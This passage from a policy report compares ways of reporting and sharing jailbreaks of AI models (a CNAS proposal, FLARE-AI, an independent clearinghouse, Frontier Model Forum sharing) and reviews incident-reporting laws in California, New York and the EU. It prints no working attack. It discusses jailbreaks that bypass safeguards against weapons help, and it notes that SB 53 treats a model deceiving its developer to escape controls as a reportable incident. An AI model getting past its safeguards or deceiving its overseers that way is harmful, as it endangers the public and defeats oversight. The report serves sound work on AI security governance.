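A CNAS proposal by Ben Hayum would give much of this work to two US agencies: the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government systems. The agencies would receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants on other companies' models, grade them and "authorize public disclosure" in a way that limits the danger. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

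The government would then match its response to the grade. It might ask for a fix, require identity checks or cut off public access. It could also help likely victims, such as hospitals, strengthen their defenses. Such a system would have been useful in the Fable 5 dispute, when officials imposed export controls without an established way of assessing the jailbreak.

The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse, had begun to collect and prioritize software flaws from many industries. The announcement doesn't mention jailbreaks. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the program is separate from the government's arrangements for testing leading AI models before release. If a jailbroken model found a serious flaw in banking software, that flaw would belong in Gold Eagle, but the jailbreak would have to be reported elsewhere.

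### Sharing between developers

Leading developers already exchange some jailbreaks privately. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members may share information about flaws (including jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving defenses.

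The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared whole collections of jailbreaks, but it gave no numbers. Longpre and colleagues, however, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Both statements could be true, since outsiders can't see confidential exchanges. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked the forum to publish how much members use the agreement.

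Members' models still differ in how hard they are to break, despite the sharing. FAR.AI found Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro far easier to break than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (see section 6), although all three developers had been in the agreement for over a year. Grok was even easier to break, and its maker isn't a member. The forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers.

A researcher who tells one member about a jailbreak therefore can't assume that the others will hear of it. The agreement also covers only the most serious risks, so a jailbreak that produces insults or fake nude images may not qualify.

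| | FLARE-AI | Independent clearinghouse | CNAS proposal | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit a jailbreak? | Anyone, even anonymously | Anyone who passes an identity check | Not specified | Members |
| Who holds it? | The recipients the reporter chooses | The clearinghouse, developers and governments | CAISI and the NSA | Members that receive it |
| Who decides about publication? | The reporter, within their agreements | The clearinghouse and the finder, after an embargo | The agencies | Members share in confidence |
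| Does it exist? | As a demonstration since July 2026 | No | No | Yes |

### A collection of jailbreaks is a target

A thief who broke into a central store of working jailbreaks could get past many companies' safeguards at once. Software companies have had private reports of security flaws stolen. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had read its reports and apparently used one to attack Firefox users.

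FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports by default, so there is no central store of them to steal. But each recipient gets a copy, so the security of a report sent to ten organizations depends on the least careful one. The forum's members have the same problem on a smaller scale.

The clearinghouse would be the most tempting target, because it would also host examples for training classifiers. Even the NSA, which guards its secrets much better than a new nonprofit could, has lost dangerous ones. It had exploited a flaw in Windows for years when hackers published its tool for doing so in 2017. Within weeks, attackers used that tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted hospitals across the UK.

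Any of these systems could reduce the danger by leaving the prompt out of the first report (see section 7). The clearinghouse would still need prompts for grading and retesting, but it could keep them offline and delete the harmful answers.

### Poor reports may swamp the good ones

The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (July 2026) reported that AI-scale volumes of disclosures were overwhelming software maintainers. The problem could be worse for jailbreak reports, because anyone can change a few words of a prompt and submit it as new. Security researchers warned the makers of FLARE-AI about this and suggested software that recognizes reports with similar meanings as well as exact copies.

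Sending each report to every organization multiplies the time wasted on bad ones. If a worthless report takes 20 minutes to reject, sending it to 12 organizations wastes four hours of staff time, while a clearinghouse would spend only 20 minutes rejecting it. This is the best practical argument for checking reports before passing them on.

Identity checks would discourage spam, but they would also deter people who fear being banned or sued. A better rule might be to accept anonymous reports but prioritize only those with clear evidence, such as the number of attempts and successes.

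CNAS proposes that agencies reproduce each attack and try variants on other models, which takes far more work than reading a form. Agencies would need to sort reports before testing them, and a hobbyist's jailbreak might wait behind one from Amazon. Developers who share reports among themselves can avoid much of the noise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defends the agreement's narrow scope partly on these grounds, but that scope also excludes most of the jailbreaks that ordinary users find.

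### Developers may fear what they learn

Fear of lawsuits may already lead some developers to ignore reports (see section 5). FLARE-AI could add to that fear, since every recipient gets a dated report and knows that others may have one too. These reports are good for victims, but they give a cautious company a reason not to connect its systems to FLARE-AI.

The clearinghouse would create even more evidence that could be used against a company in court, including a grade from outside the company. But a company that fixed a jailbreak within the agreed embargo could cite that record in its defense.

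Telling the government is riskier because, after the Fable 5 order, a developer might reasonably worry that reporting a jailbreak of its own system would get a product shut down. CNAS's plan for proportionate responses would help only if developers believed officials would follow it.

The forum warns that companies share less information when sharing exposes them to penalties, and it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from legal duties to report. In aviation, American pilots have been able to report dangerous mistakes to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports promptly. A similar system for jailbreaks could prevent a report from being used in a lawsuit without protecting a developer that did nothing about the reported jailbreak.

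### Somebody may suppress the finding

CNAS's phrase "authorize public disclosure" could mean that the agencies decide what they themselves publish, or that anyone who finds a flaw needs their permission to publish it. Requiring permission would be hard to reconcile with the First Amendment, at least for someone who has signed no agreement (see section 3). But a researcher who wants the government's help might accept secrecy as a condition.

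The NSA also has a conflict of interest. If a foreign government uses a chatbot, a jailbreak of it could be valuable for spying, as the Windows flaw was. Officials might also delay a report that embarrassed a favored company, or rush out one about a company they disliked.

Private organizations can also keep findings from the public. The forum's members could all know about a serious jailbreak and never disclose it. The clearinghouse would set NDA terms for its submitters, so the reliability of its promise to help them publish depends on how independent it is from the developers that fund it. FLARE-AI best avoids this problem because the reporter keeps control over publication, but that also means it can't stop anyone from publishing a dangerous prompt the next day.

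One compromise could be modeled on CERT/CC's 45-day rule (see section 1). A clearinghouse or agency would announce by default that a jailbreak existed, along with its class and success rate, and would have to give written reasons for any delay. It could withhold the prompt for much longer. Government experts would still be the best people to check a model's answers about biological weapons, but they can do that without controlling the announcement.

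### What incident-reporting laws add

The systems above are voluntary. California, New York and the EU legally require some developers to report incidents, but these laws mostly cover harm that has already happened.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. The law lists four kinds:

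- someone gains access to a model's trained parameters, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A jailbreak that someone merely reports is none of these. The user has deceived the model rather than been deceived by it, and has not accessed or changed its parameters. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a jailbreak that helped someone poison one person would probably not count either.

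New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered critical failures of technical controls that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well have qualified. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, so such a jailbreak probably no longer qualifies.

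The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also counts, which might cover the use of a jailbreak to make sexual images of a real person.

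The table applies the three laws to a jailbreak that gives instructions for a chemical weapon.

| | A researcher reports it and nobody misuses it | Someone uses it to kill one person | Someone uses it to kill 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No report required | Probably no report required | Report required, if the model gave expert-level help that wasn't publicly available |
| New York | Probably no report required | Probably no report required | Probably as in California |
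| EU | No report required | Report required | Report required |

The Frontier Model Forum prefers to leave near-misses to voluntary sharing, because broad reporting duties could overwhelm officials with minor cases. This is a fair objection to requiring a report for every jailbreak, but it is much weaker for universal jailbreaks that bypass the safeguards against mass-casualty weapons. Those are rarer, and waiting for a disaster before reporting them would defeat much of the purpose.

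SB 53 may affect jailbreaks more through another rule, which prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that privately receives a working jailbreak for biological weapons doesn't have to disclose the report, but it can't safely announce that nobody has broken its safeguards.

Congress may change these rules. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) described one proposal in June. *Congress moves at tech pace* discusses another, the FRONTIER Act, which would combine incident reporting and independent audits with limits on state laws.

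Of the federal bills, only the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) is mainly about flaws. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced it in the House on June 18. Under Deborah Ross's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set up a national database of AI flaws and help develop norms for when to make them public. The amendment defines a flaw in almost the same words as FLARE-AI and states that neither malicious intent nor harm is necessary. An unused jailbreak would clearly count as a flaw, but reporting it would be voluntary.
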